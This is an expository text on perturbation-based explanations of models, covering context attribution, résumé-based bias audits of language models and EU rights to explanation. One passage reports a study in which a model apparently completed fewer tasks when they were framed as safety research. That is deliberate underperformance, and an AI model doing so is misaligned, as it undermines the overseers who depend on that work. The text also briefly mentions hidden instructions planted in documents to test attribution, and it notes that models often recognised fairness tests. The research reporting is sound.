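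Sara Hooker and colleagues noticed that the successful methods tended to delete whole objects, while the others deleted pixels scattered across the picture. A network can often infer an isolated deleted pixel from its neighbours, so the test may favour smooth importance maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that smoothing a method's map improved its ROAR result on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) calls this a "blurriness bias".

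Blurriness can't explain why random deletion, which is as scattered as possible, beat the three common methods. The colour used to fill the deleted pixels may be part of the reason. Replacing an object's outline with a flat colour leaves the outline visible, so a retrained network could learn to recognise the object from the shape of the deleted area. Deleting the edges in a picture, which requires no knowledge of the network, also did worse than random deletion.

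Retraining also changes which model is under study. Sara Hooker and colleagues defend retraining with an artificial dataset of 16 features, only four of which carry information about the label. They deleted the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which they regard as an error of that test. With retraining, it didn't fall until they began deleting the informative features. But all 16 features share a source of noise, so a linear model can use the 12 to cancel the noise in the other four, and the least-squares model in this example would do so. The original model did rely on the 12, although a retrained model could do without them, just as the risk score relied on arrests that a retrained model could replace with charges.

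### Teaching a model what a missing word looks like

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) examined this problem in text in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. In one of their examples, a model learns to label single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, an analyst replaces the word with a placeholder and subtracts the new output from the old one. The new output is the same for every word, because the model always sees only the placeholder, which never appeared in the labelled training data. That output depends largely on accidents of training, such as the random starting weights, whereas people expect an explanation to describe what the model learned from the data.

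Hase and colleagues compared five ways to remove a word:

- cut it out and close the gap
- replace it with the placeholder
- replace the list of numbers that represents it with zeros
- block the model's other words from using it
- average the predictions over substitutes drawn from a language model

They deleted 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa, two early transformers (the kind of network behind today's language models). Accuracy fell least with the placeholder and blocking. On film reviews, using zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using the placeholder. Averaging over substitutes produced the most natural texts but was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, possibly because a natural substitute has its own meaning. For example, "terrible" fits the gap in "the film was ___" as well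 as "wonderful" does.

To fix this, they gave the model a second copy of each training text, with the same label but 50% to 95% of the words missing. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, while accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. After this training, the choice of removal method made almost no difference. Unlike ROAR, this approach produces one model that does the task and also handles missing words, so it can be used to explain a single prediction. But a company that has already deployed an ordinary model would have to replace it, or the explanations would describe a different model from the one in use.

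Hase and colleagues then looked for the words whose removal lowers the model's confidence most. Their search starts from ten random selections of words, changes each one slightly, and keeps a change if removing the new selection lowers confidence more. Every method had a limit of about 1,000 passes through the model. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, this search lowered BERT's confidence by 72.8 points, compared with 52.0 for LIME and 55.8 for trying random selections and keeping the best.

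The comparison favours the search, which optimises the score it is judged by. The score also depends on how the model treats missing words. When BERT was trained on incomplete texts, the search lowered its confidence by only 47.8 points, about a third less than without that training.

### Removing sentences from a prompt

The same question arises with models newer than BERT and ResNet-50. When a language model answers from documents in its prompt, a user may want to know which documents the answer depends on. Removing whole sentences avoids some of the problems with blanking out pixels or single words, because a document with one sentence missing usually still reads like an ordinary document.

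The analyst keeps the original answer R fixed and measures how likely the model would have been to write it without passage i:

sᵢ = log p(R | all passages) − log p(R | all passages except i)

This takes one run per passage, plus one for the full prompt. It also requires access to the probability of a given answer, which a service that returns only text doesn't provide.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of runs by removing many sentences at once. It drops each sentence with probability one half, records the log-odds of the original answer, and repeats this at least 32 times. It then fits an additive model that gives each sentence a weight, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 runs were enough because two sentences accounted for nearly all the change.

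Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small language models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 runs, its top-ranked sentences mattered at least as much as those chosen by attention weights, gradients, text similarity or single deletions. When the researchers hid instructions in the documents to make the model give a false answer, ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first in more than 95% of cases.

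An additive model can't represent words that work only in combination. In "Her acting never fails to impress", removing "never" turns praise into criticism, but "never" isn't a positive word. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, therefore assign weights to sets of words or sentences:

f(m) = Σₖ (−1)^(m·k) F(k)

Here m lists which inputs are present, k picks out a set of inputs, and F(k) is the weight of that set. The sign depends on whether an even or odd number of the set's members are present. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ sets, but nearly all the weights are close to zero. SPEX chooses its deletions using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering a message from a noisy signal, which lets it find the few large weights without trying every set. In a question with 128 sentences of background, its top-ranked set of three matched the three sentences that human annotators had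 marked as necessary.

SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 inputs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut this to about a tenth by using their finding that when a large set of inputs matters to a language model's output, its smaller subsets usually matter too. They train a collection of small decision trees on the results of random deletions, because such trees fit this pattern easily, and then read the important sets from the trees. They measure an explanation's accuracy by how much of the variation in the output it predicts under new random deletions. ProxySPEX scored about 15% to 25% higher than an additive model.

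In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) return to deleting one word at a time. They estimate the effects of all these deletions with a number of runs that doesn't grow with the length of the prompt, though halving the permitted error slightly more than doubles that number. Their method gradually reduces the model's attention to a word, measures the derivatives in random directions, and uses them to predict the effect of removing the word completely, so it needs access to the model's internals. Its guarantee also requires the combined effects of many partial removals to fade quickly, and they warn that not every way of reducing a word's influence meets this condition. They tested the method on a small retrieval task with Llama-3.2-1B, which is far smaller than the leading models.

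| Method | Result | Model runs for 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Single deletions | effect of each sentence | 101 |
| ContextCite | additive weights | 32 to 256 |
| SPEX | weights for sets | about 20,000 |
| ProxySPEX | weights for sets | about 2,000 |
| Liaw and colleagues | estimated effect of each sentence | depends on the permitted error |

*Focus-LIME* (2026) uses a cheaper model to find the relevant part of a long contract, then tests only that part on the main model. With GPT-4o as the main model, this scored 0.481 on a measure of how much the top-ranked words matter, compared with 0.489 when GPT-4o did both steps and 0 for ordinary LIME. However, *AttriBoT* (2024) found that scores from smaller substitute models agreed less with those from the main model.

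### Two passages with the same fact

Suppose a prompt contains two passages, A and B, and both state that a museum closes at six. A user asks for the closing time and the model answers "six". These invented figures give the probability of that answer:

| Passages in the prompt | Probability of "six" |
|---|---|
| A and B | 95% |
| A only | 94% |
| B only | 94% |
| neither | 5% |

Deleting either passage alone lowers the probability by only one point, which suggests that neither matters, but deleting both lowers it by 90. SHAP gives each passage 45 points, the average of the 89 it adds when included first and the 1 it adds when included second. Together, the passages add 88 points less than the sum of what each adds alone (95 − 94 − 94 + 5 = −88). Kang and colleagues interpret such negative values as a sign of redundancy.

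This situation is common because documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap, as *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) observes. Computing exact SHAP values is feasible only when there are few documents, since even ten documents give 1,024 combinations.

Random deletions work well when two passages contain the same fact, but not when ten do. ContextCite removes both passages in about a quarter of its runs. If five passages contain the closing time, all five are missing in one run out of 32 on average, and the chance that this happens at least once in 32 runs is 64%. With ten copies, the chance is 3%. The method would then probably find that no passage matters, as single deletions do, because at least one copy would remain in every run.

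Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, argue that repeated information should get no credit, because otherwise someone could make a claim look well supported by repeating it. In their example, a person asks for directions to a café, A says to turn left and B repeats this. The researchers want A to get the credit and B to get almost none. But their score measures what a passage adds to all the others, and since A adds nothing to B either, both get zero. Sengupta and colleagues prove this for exact duplicates. Such a score can find passages that can be safely deleted one at a time, but it can't identify where the answer came from.

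*MaxShapley* (2025) instead divides the credit, giving more to the more relevant source. A language model judges how well each source supports each key point of an answer, so the method measures support for the answer, not whether the answering model used the source. That may be enough for a publisher seeking payment, but an engineer tracing an error needs to know what the model used. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a model misreads a sentence, and that sentence causes its answer even though nothing in the documents supports it.

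A quick test for redundancy is to compare the largest drop from removing one passage with the drop from removing all of them. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) calculates both. In the museum example, removing either passage alone lowers the log-probability by at most 0.01, but removing both lowers it by 2.9. A gap like this means either that passages repeat each other or that many of them contribute a little.

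### When the model already knows the answer

A passage can also repeat what the model learned in training. If a prompt states that Paris is the capital of France, removing that sentence changes the model's output little, even if every other document is removed too.

Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, tried to rule out such knowledge by using linguistics olympiad puzzles, which give all the necessary information about an unfamiliar language in a few examples. They removed examples that a question depended on. The models rarely declined to answer, and often still answered correctly. The models may have seen the puzzles before or inferred the missing rule from other languages, and deletion alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

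*Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether deletion scores can show if an answer came from the passage it cites. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, single deletions scored between 0.541 and 0.667 on six models, and removing all the documents scored between 0.619 and 0.751. ContextCite, with 64 runs per claim on one of the models, scored 0.507. These are poor results for checking citations, although ContextCite was designed for a different task, predicting the effect of deletions.

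*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adds a rule for separating information supplied by the passages from the model's own knowledge. The rule divides each passage's positive deletion score by the total. If a passage's share is below 1/k, where k is the number of passages, the rule attributes its content mainly to the model's own knowledge. But unless all the shares are equal, at least one must be below 1/k. If an answer needs two passages and their shares are 60% and 40%, the rule attributes the second passage's content mainly to the model's own knowledge, even if that content was new to the model.

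### What is a small change in a text?

Counting the changed words is the simplest way to measure a change in a text, but it captures little of the change in meaning. Removing "not" from "do not give this drug to children" changes one word and reverses the instruction. "Pay within thirty days" and "you have a month to settle the bill" have no words in common but mean nearly the same thing. A distance function that counts words would therefore treat the reversed instruction as a smaller change than the paraphrase.

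An analyst can instead use a language model to convert both texts into lists of numbers, then measure the distance between the lists. This usually places paraphrases closer together, but the distance depends on what that language model learned, and two sentences that differ only by "not" may still be close. Measuring the change by its effect on the model being explained would be circular, as it was for credit categories.

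Even changes that preserve the meaning can alter an explanation. When a paraphrase does this, the explanation partly reflects the wording. Sengupta and colleagues point out that rewording an instruction or reordering the documents can shift the importance scores while the model's answer stays the same.

Another approach is to control what else varies instead of measuring the size of the change. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) compares documents such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Tokyo", along with a true fact about another country and a sentence about snow. All the documents for a question have exactly the same number of tokens, so if the model's answer changes when Tokyo replaces Paris, document length can't be the reason.

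### The same work under two descriptions

A matched comparison can also change a whole description, as when auditors change the personal details in a prompt about a job applicant. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI changed how it framed the work it gave its GPT-6 Astra model. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI framed the work as safety research, and about 16% when OpenAI framed it as capabilities research, which aims to make models more capable.

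The comparison is good evidence that the description affected the result, because OpenAI matched the tasks. The model completed over a third fewer items, a gap of 6 points. Deleting one word at a time might not have revealed this, since a description of safety research usually mentions its purpose more than once, and the remaining mentions would make up for the missing one.

The comparison doesn't show which part of the description mattered, because changing "capabilities" to "safety" also changes what the finished code is for and who might use it. An average can't show whether the model did slightly worse on every task or abandoned a few of them.

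Some safety research sounds harmful out of context, such as teaching a model to evade a monitor in order to find the monitor's weaknesses. A further experiment could keep the label "safety research" and change only the purpose, from repairing a monitor to evading one. If the model did worse only when the purpose was evasion, the apparent harm would explain the result better than the label.

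## Hiring tests: changing a name, a sex or a race

OpenAI's test kept the work the same and changed its description. Social scientists have used this design for decades to look for discrimination in hiring. In a correspondence test, they send employers job applications that match except for a detail that suggests the applicant's race or sex, and count the replies. Here the employer is the black box, but auditors now run the same test on language models that screen applicants. Unlike the search for the law students' nearest counterfactuals, this test doesn't require a number for how large a change of race is, but the auditor still has to decide what else changes when race does.

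### Emily, Greg, Lakisha and Jamal

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) describe the best-known correspondence test in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* Between July 2001 and May 2002, they sent about 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago, according to Chicago Booth's *Racial Bias in Hiring*. They randomly assigned each résumé a name that sounded either white or African American.

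Résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, report a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, with a callback rate of 6.5% for Black names. At those rates, an applicant with a white name has to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, while an applicant with a Black name has to send about 15.

Random assignment means that the résumés under the two kinds of name were equally good on average, so the names must have caused the gap. But the gap is an average over many employers, and nobody can tell what a particular employer would have done with the same résumé under another name.

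The effect of the name also depended on the rest of the résumé. A summary by J-PAL, a research centre that studies poverty, reports that better résumés received 30% more callbacks than weaker ones when the name sounded white, but not significantly more when it sounded Black. An experiment that used only weak résumés would therefore have found a smaller racial gap.

### What else a name suggests

Bertrand and Mullainathan used names to change the race that an employer was likely to perceive, but names can also suggest social class. If employers avoided Lakisha partly because they assumed she was poor, the 50% difference in callbacks would reflect discrimination by both race and class. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence of this, but Crabtree and colleagues (2022) note that few studies have tested whether names convey only the race that researchers intend.

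Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked people which race they associated with various names. They were less likely to perceive Jalen and Nia as Black than DaShawn and Tanisha. Highly educated Black mothers more often choose names like the first two, while less educated Black mothers more often choose names like the last two. So the choice of names can change the result of an audit. If Jalen gets more callbacks than DaShawn, employers may be responding to class, or they may not have realised that Jalen is Black. An auditor can separate these explanations only by also measuring what race and class people infer from each name.

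### The same test on a language model

A language model is easier to test than an employer because an auditor can submit one résumé twice under different names and compare the two answers.

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) did this with Claude 2.0, an early model from Anthropic, in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. They used a language model to write 70 yes-or-no questions about people, such as whether a firm should offer a job to a junior accountant, and made sure that "yes" was always the better outcome for the person. Filling in nine ages, three genders and five races gave 9,450 prompts. For each group they measured the change in the log-odds of "yes":

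score = log[p / (1 − p)] for the group − log[p / (1 − p)] for a white man of 60

Here p is the probability of "yes". A score of 1 would raise a 50% chance to 73%. Women, non-binary people and people of every non-white race had positive scores, while people over 60 had negative ones. When names replaced the stated race and gender, the scores were much smaller, and the score for Black people was no longer statistically significant. One of the names was Jalen Washington. Gaddis's results suggest that Jalen is a weak signal of race, at least to human readers, although the surname may make the race clearer.

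Rewriting the questions in an emotional style made the differences larger, and rewriting them as a formal list of facts made them smaller, but neither changed their direction. Adding a statement that discrimination is illegal reduced the average score to about 0.15, which is close to zero but would still raise a 50% chance to about 54%.

Warnings of this kind worked less well in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). Karvonen and Marks varied the names and pronouns on 111 IT workers' résumés and asked eight models whether to interview each person. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias. With a short prompt, the gaps in interview rates between groups were close to zero. When the prompt also named Meta as the employer and quoted its careers page, Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 percentage points to 11, in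 favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning removed these gaps, but telling the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought them back. Women also did better than men wherever a gap between the sexes appeared. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

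Part of the contrast between short and realistic prompts may come from how many candidates the models accepted. Mistral Small accepted 87% of them with the short prompt and 40% with the realistic one. When nearly everyone gets an interview, few candidates are near the borderline, so changing a name can change fewer outcomes. A shift in log-odds that produces an 11-point gap at 40% acceptance would produce a gap of about 5 points at 87%. The measured gap with the short prompt was 2 points, so acceptance rates probably explain only part of the difference.

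The models' written reasons did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the name and pronouns, and found no mention of race or sex in the reasoning. The model accepted one résumé under the name Tamika Williams, citing 20 years of increasingly responsible experience. It rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, citing too much government work and too little modern technology. Each explanation is plausible by itself, and only comparing them shows that something else affected the decision.

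Gao and colleagues ran a much larger test, in which 14 models assessed 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real entry-level jobs. The candidates in each pair differed only in name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted candidates with white names more often, by 2.12 percentage points. The 13 newer models either showed no significant gap or accepted candidates with Black names more often, by up to 3.01 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal comes from changes in how companies train models after the initial stage. They didn't test this, and GPT-3.5-turbo is their only example of the older pattern.

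In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found no reliable gap. They sent 40,726 requests about jobs, loans and emergency patients to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and changed only the names. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the callback gap was 0.2 points, and the margin of error excludes a gap above about half a point. The models shortlisted 56% of candidates, so a high acceptance rate can't explain this result. But the prompts were deliberately minimal, and Karvonen and Marks also found small gaps with short prompts. Gao and colleagues tested one of the same models, Qwen3.5-397B, and found that it accepted Black names more often, by 1.04 points.

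### A name, a label or a way of speaking

Stating a person's race and implying it with a name are different changes to a prompt. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four ways to signal that a user is Black or white in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They used 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice. They also asked the models to guess the user's race, and counted how often the guess was "Black" when the signal was meant to suggest that:

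| Signal in the prompt | LLaMA-3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| African American dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| First name | 4.7% to 11.2% | 8.6% to 35.6% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

The ranges for first names come from three name lists. If a model rarely connects a first name with a race, a test that changes only that name may miss a bias that would appear if the prompt stated the race.

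The choice of signal could reverse the conclusion. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, Black users appeared to receive the more favourable answers under at least one signal, and white users did under another. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), an audit of six models for recruitment, identifies the stated demographic label as the main cause of the differences it found. Job advertisements that stressed qualities such as assertiveness also lowered the scores of female candidates.

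Some signals of race or sex change other things too. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. The work history, education and skills stayed the same, but the name, title, pronouns, affiliations and a few descriptive phrases varied. For example, the female version of one administrator's résumé described an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", while the male version described a "technical" professional and a "technical lead".

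Five models estimated a salary for every version, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior one. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates in both roles, by 0.98% to 2.82%. But "technical lead" is different work from "people manager", so a recruiter might offer more for it whatever the person's sex. Keita and colleagues therefore tested 300 résumés with the same phrases in both versions. Where the name, title and pronouns still had a detectable effect, that effect accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

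Their comparisons between Black and white applicants are closer to comparisons between a Black applicant and one of unknown race. When asked the applicant's race, four models identified the Black versions as Black almost every time. They identified the white versions as white only 8% of the time, and mostly answered that they couldn't tell.

### Can race change while everything else stays the same?

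These problems arise because a name or a phrase is an imperfect substitute for race or sex. A deeper objection is that no perfect substitute could exist. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue this about sex in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, and Issa Kohler-Hausmann earlier made a similar argument about race in discrimination law.

They discuss a well-known case from the 1970s, in which the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate school but only 35% of the women. Within departments the gap disappeared, because more women applied to departments that were harder to get into. The usual causal analysis treats department as something that sex affects:

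department = f(sex)

admission = g(sex, department)

To find the direct effect of sex, an analyst holds department fixed and switches sex in the second equation. This assumes modularity, which means that each link can change without disturbing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. Being a woman in a given society includes facing certain expectations about work and study. If an analyst removes all such social features and leaves only the body, sex becomes a trait like shoe size, and discrimination by shoe size is not what people object to when they object to sexism. They apply the same criticism to most interpretations of résumé tests.

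In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) try to answer the objection. They illustrate it with a Black applicant named Jamal who attended Howard University, a historically Black institution. If his race is changed to white, his name and university stay the same but suggest different things about him. A white man who went to Howard has made a different choice from a Black man who did, even though their résumés are the same.

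Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that similarity is too vague to settle which imagined person to use in a test, and that different choices can make the same claim true or false. For example, to test the claim that Nora would have been admitted if she had not been Latina, someone has to imagine a person who is as similar to Nora as possible but not Latina. That person could have Nora's income and school, or those Nora would probably have had if she had grown up in a white family. Kasirzadeh and Smart also argue that switching race alone makes sense only if race is a biological trait, a view they regard as scientifically outdated.

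### Three replies

One reply is that a correspondence test changes what the employer reads, not the applicant, who is fictitious and has no childhood or social position to adjust. Mossé and colleagues attribute a version of this view to Greiner and Rubin, who propose that discrimination occurs when the perception of race causes worse treatment. Kasirzadeh and Smart reject replacing race with perceived race because people don't agree on what they are perceiving. That is a reason to be careful with the word "race" in the conclusion, but it doesn't affect the finding that employers called Emily more often than Lakisha.

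The reply is stronger for a computer program with a race column, such as the model of the law students' grades. Both values of the column are valid inputs, and the difference between the two outputs is a fact about the program, whatever race is. The question of what race is matters when someone interprets that difference. If the difference is zero, the column doesn't affect the output for this applicant, though the program may still rely on proxies for race.

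Causal models can also let other features change along with race. Mossé and colleagues treat race as a summary of more detailed facts, much as "red" summarises crimson and scarlet. If a bird pecks at red objects, their redness causes the pecking, even though nobody can change an object's redness without changing its particular shade. Similarly, a change of race could consist of changes to name, neighbourhood and schooling. The analyst has to list these changes, and critics can then dispute the list.

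Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that writing the list still requires moral judgment. A 2019 essay in *Phenomenal World* adds that causal methods that trace the effects of race along several paths still begin by switching a race variable at the top of a diagram. These replies show that an auditor can state exactly which entries change instead of relying on the description "the same person with another race", which remains imprecise.

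### One application, three changes

Suppose a program scores job applications from 0 to 100 and recommends an interview for scores of 60 or higher. Jamal Robinson's application lists six years of experience, a degree from Howard, an address in a mostly Black neighbourhood and his race. An auditor reruns it with three different changes, keeping his experience the same. All the scores in this example are invented.

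| What the auditor changes | New entries | Score | Claim under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 57 | – |
| Race field | white | 57 | The program uses the recorded race |
| Race field and name | white, Greg Baker | 59 | The program uses the recorded race or what the name suggests |
| Race field, name, school and address | white, Greg Baker, Georgetown, mostly white neighbourhood | 64 | The program favours a set of details more typical of white applicants |

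The company could cite the second row and truthfully report that changing the applicant's race has no effect. A critic could cite the last row and report that a white applicant with the same experience would have got an interview. Both have run the same program on the same application, but they disagree about what counts as changing the applicant's race.

The name adds 2 points, which is hard to justify because a name has no bearing on how well someone does the job. The 5 points for school and address are harder to judge. Some could reflect a difference in training, and some could arise because the program uses the school or neighbourhood as a proxy for race. Changing only the address would help separate these effects, as would replacing Howard with a university that has similar courses and academic standing but a different racial mix.

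Karvonen and Marks ran a test close to the second of these. They removed the names from résumés and added membership of a college alumni network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are in the same cities and have roughly similar standing. When the prompt included details about Meta as the company, the models favoured the candidates from the historically Black colleges.

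The order of the changes matters too. Suppose changing the school and address first would have raised the score from 57 to 61. They would then account for 4 points instead of 5, and the name for 3 instead of 2. SHAP averages over the possible orders, which here gives 4.5 points to the school and address and 2.5 to the name.

*PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) uses this average to split the effect of sex or race into an effect through education and experience, an effect through name and address, and a remaining direct effect. It uses 60,884 artificial résumés, built from US population statistics so that education, experience, names and home states vary between groups roughly as they do in the population. In 6 of 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and attribute, the direct effect and the effect through the other features were both significant but cancelled out, so comparing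 average scores would not have detected either.

The direct effect is difficult to interpret. Yu and colleagues found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 cases where the résumé did not state the person's sex or race or include a photograph. They conclude that the models inferred sex or race from details such as the name. But an effect that passes through the name is indirect, and a model can't respond to something that appears nowhere in its input. Their method merges rare categories into larger groups to make the estimates more stable. If it merged names this way, the groups would lose some of the information in the names, and the method would count the effect of that information as direct.

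The auditor could widen the change further by giving Greg Baker more experience than Jamal, since discrimination by earlier employers may have limited Jamal's. If every feature changes to match what is typical of white applicants, the test compares the average scores of the two groups. The gap between those averages can matter, but it doesn't show how the program treats people with the same qualifications.

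### What a null result and a positive result establish

A null result shows that a particular change made no difference large enough for the test to detect. Vohra and Ravikiran checked what they could detect by adding artificial disparities to their rankings of emergency patients. They measured an added disparity of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48, but could not distinguish disparities of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero. In hiring, they collected enough extra data to rule out a ranking penalty as large as one reported in earlier research, but they could have missed a penalty of that size in lending and emergency care.

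The null result must also come from a test that allows the model to show a preference. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four identical applications under names of different races, the models ranked them all equal every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties alone don't show that the models are fair. When asked the purpose of such requests, the models said 89% of the time that they were tests of fairness or bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings in which the applications also differed in quality, which made the purpose less obvious. For these rankings, the models identified a fairness test in only about 2% of open-ended answers.

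Changing the name can change individual decisions even when the average gap is zero. Gao and colleagues counted the pairs in which one candidate got a callback and the other didn't. GPT-3.5-turbo chose only the white name in 953 pairs and only the Black name in 443. The difference, divided by 24,024 pairs, is the gap of 2.12 points, but the name changed the decision in a total of 1,396 pairs, or 5.8%. Every newer model had at least 547 such pairs, or 2.3%, including the four whose average gap was too small to distinguish from zero. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with race, since swapping one white name for another might also change a borderline decision. Running that swap as a control would show how many decisions change when the name is different but the race it suggests is the same.

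A positive result shows that the altered words or fields changed the output, if nothing else differed. It is easy to break that condition by accident. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side tests, which used a reworded prompt, the two groups of names were attached to different applications, and Black names seemed to receive ratings 0.32 points lower. The effect shrank to 0.01 once the comparison used the same applications for both groups.

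If changing only the race field changes a program's output, the program uses recorded race, and the dispute about what race is doesn't weaken that finding. A test that changes a name, a dialect or a college can show an effect of that detail, but the auditor needs more evidence to attribute the effect to race. OLMo2 7B, one of three models that Tonneau and colleagues tested, never guessed from African American dialect that a user was Black. Its advice still changed more with dialect than the other two models' advice did, possibly because it was responding to the grammar.

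Karvonen and Marks obtained such evidence for college affiliation by looking inside the models, which a black-box test can't do. They found the pattern of internal activity that distinguished Black from white people in a separate set of prompts, and neutralised it while the models read the résumés. This shrank the gap between colleges to a low level. The result suggests that the models were responding mostly to the race they associated with each college, although the pattern could also carry information about class.

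## Credit decisions: what courts and regulators ask of an explanation

A rejected credit applicant usually can't test the lender's model the way an auditor with access to a hiring model can, by submitting the same application under two names. The lender controls the model, so the applicant has to rely on the lender's explanation, which European and American law both require. The EU's highest court has suggested telling people how a change in their data would have changed the result, while American regulators have suggested comparing the applicant with an average. These two approaches gave different rankings in the invented loan score, so the choice between them can determine which reason an applicant hears.

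### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile-phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the court papers call CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which found that she was not creditworthy enough. CK asked for "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to receive about decisions that rest solely on automated processing.

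The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this didn't explain her score. A weight means little unless the scale of the input is also known. Suppose a formula gives equal weight to age in years and to sex, coded as 0 or 1. A change of sex then counts as much as one year of age. If the formula first rescales age to run from 0 to 1, a change of sex counts as much as the gap between the youngest and oldest people, and the company can still truthfully report equal weights.

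The information CK received also implied that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the refusal. Dun & Bradstreet added nothing after the ruling, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had done enough. CK went back to court, and the court appointed an expert. The expert concluded that she needed at least this information:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as date of birth, address and sex
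- the mathematical formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

To let her check it, the company should also list the scores it produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

When a credit score assigns points by interval, testing it with a small change to an input can miss that input's effect. If everyone aged 25 to 34 gets the same points, changing an age from 30 to 31 doesn't change the score, even if the points change sharply at 35.

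The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the GDPR requires. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judges held that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data it used, so that she can contest the decision. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company also has to explain any difference between the actual assessment and the one it described to her.

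The judges added that, for credit scoring of this kind, the Vienna court could find it enough for the company to tell CK how much a change in her data would have altered the result. This describes a perturbation test, but the judgment doesn't specify which data to vary, how far, or whether to vary one item at a time. A company could report the effect of a different address, age or sex. To identify the smallest of these changes, it would need a distance function, which the judgment doesn't supply. The passage is only a suggestion, so a national court could accept another kind of explanation.

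Dun & Bradstreet had argued that further details were trade secrets. The judges ruled that a company making this claim must give the information to the data-protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. They rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of 'abusive' request for access* reports a later judgment that, since March 2026, has let companies refuse access requests whose sole purpose is to obtain compensation for an alleged breach of the GDPR. That shouldn't affect people like CK, who want to understand and contest a credit decision.

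### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act adds a second right to an explanation. Someone significantly affected by a decision can ask what role an AI system played in it and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include assessing people's creditworthiness. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the organisation that uses the system must answer, not the developer. The right also applies when a human takes part in the decision, whereas the GDPR provisions that CK relied on cover only fully automated decisions.

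It is unclear whether applicants can use Article 86 yet. In July 2026, the European Union amended the act and postponed the main rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, shows that most of the act's other rules took effect on the original date. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* says that obligations the amendments don't address keep their dates. Article 86 is outside the postponed sections, which suggests that it has applied since August 2026.

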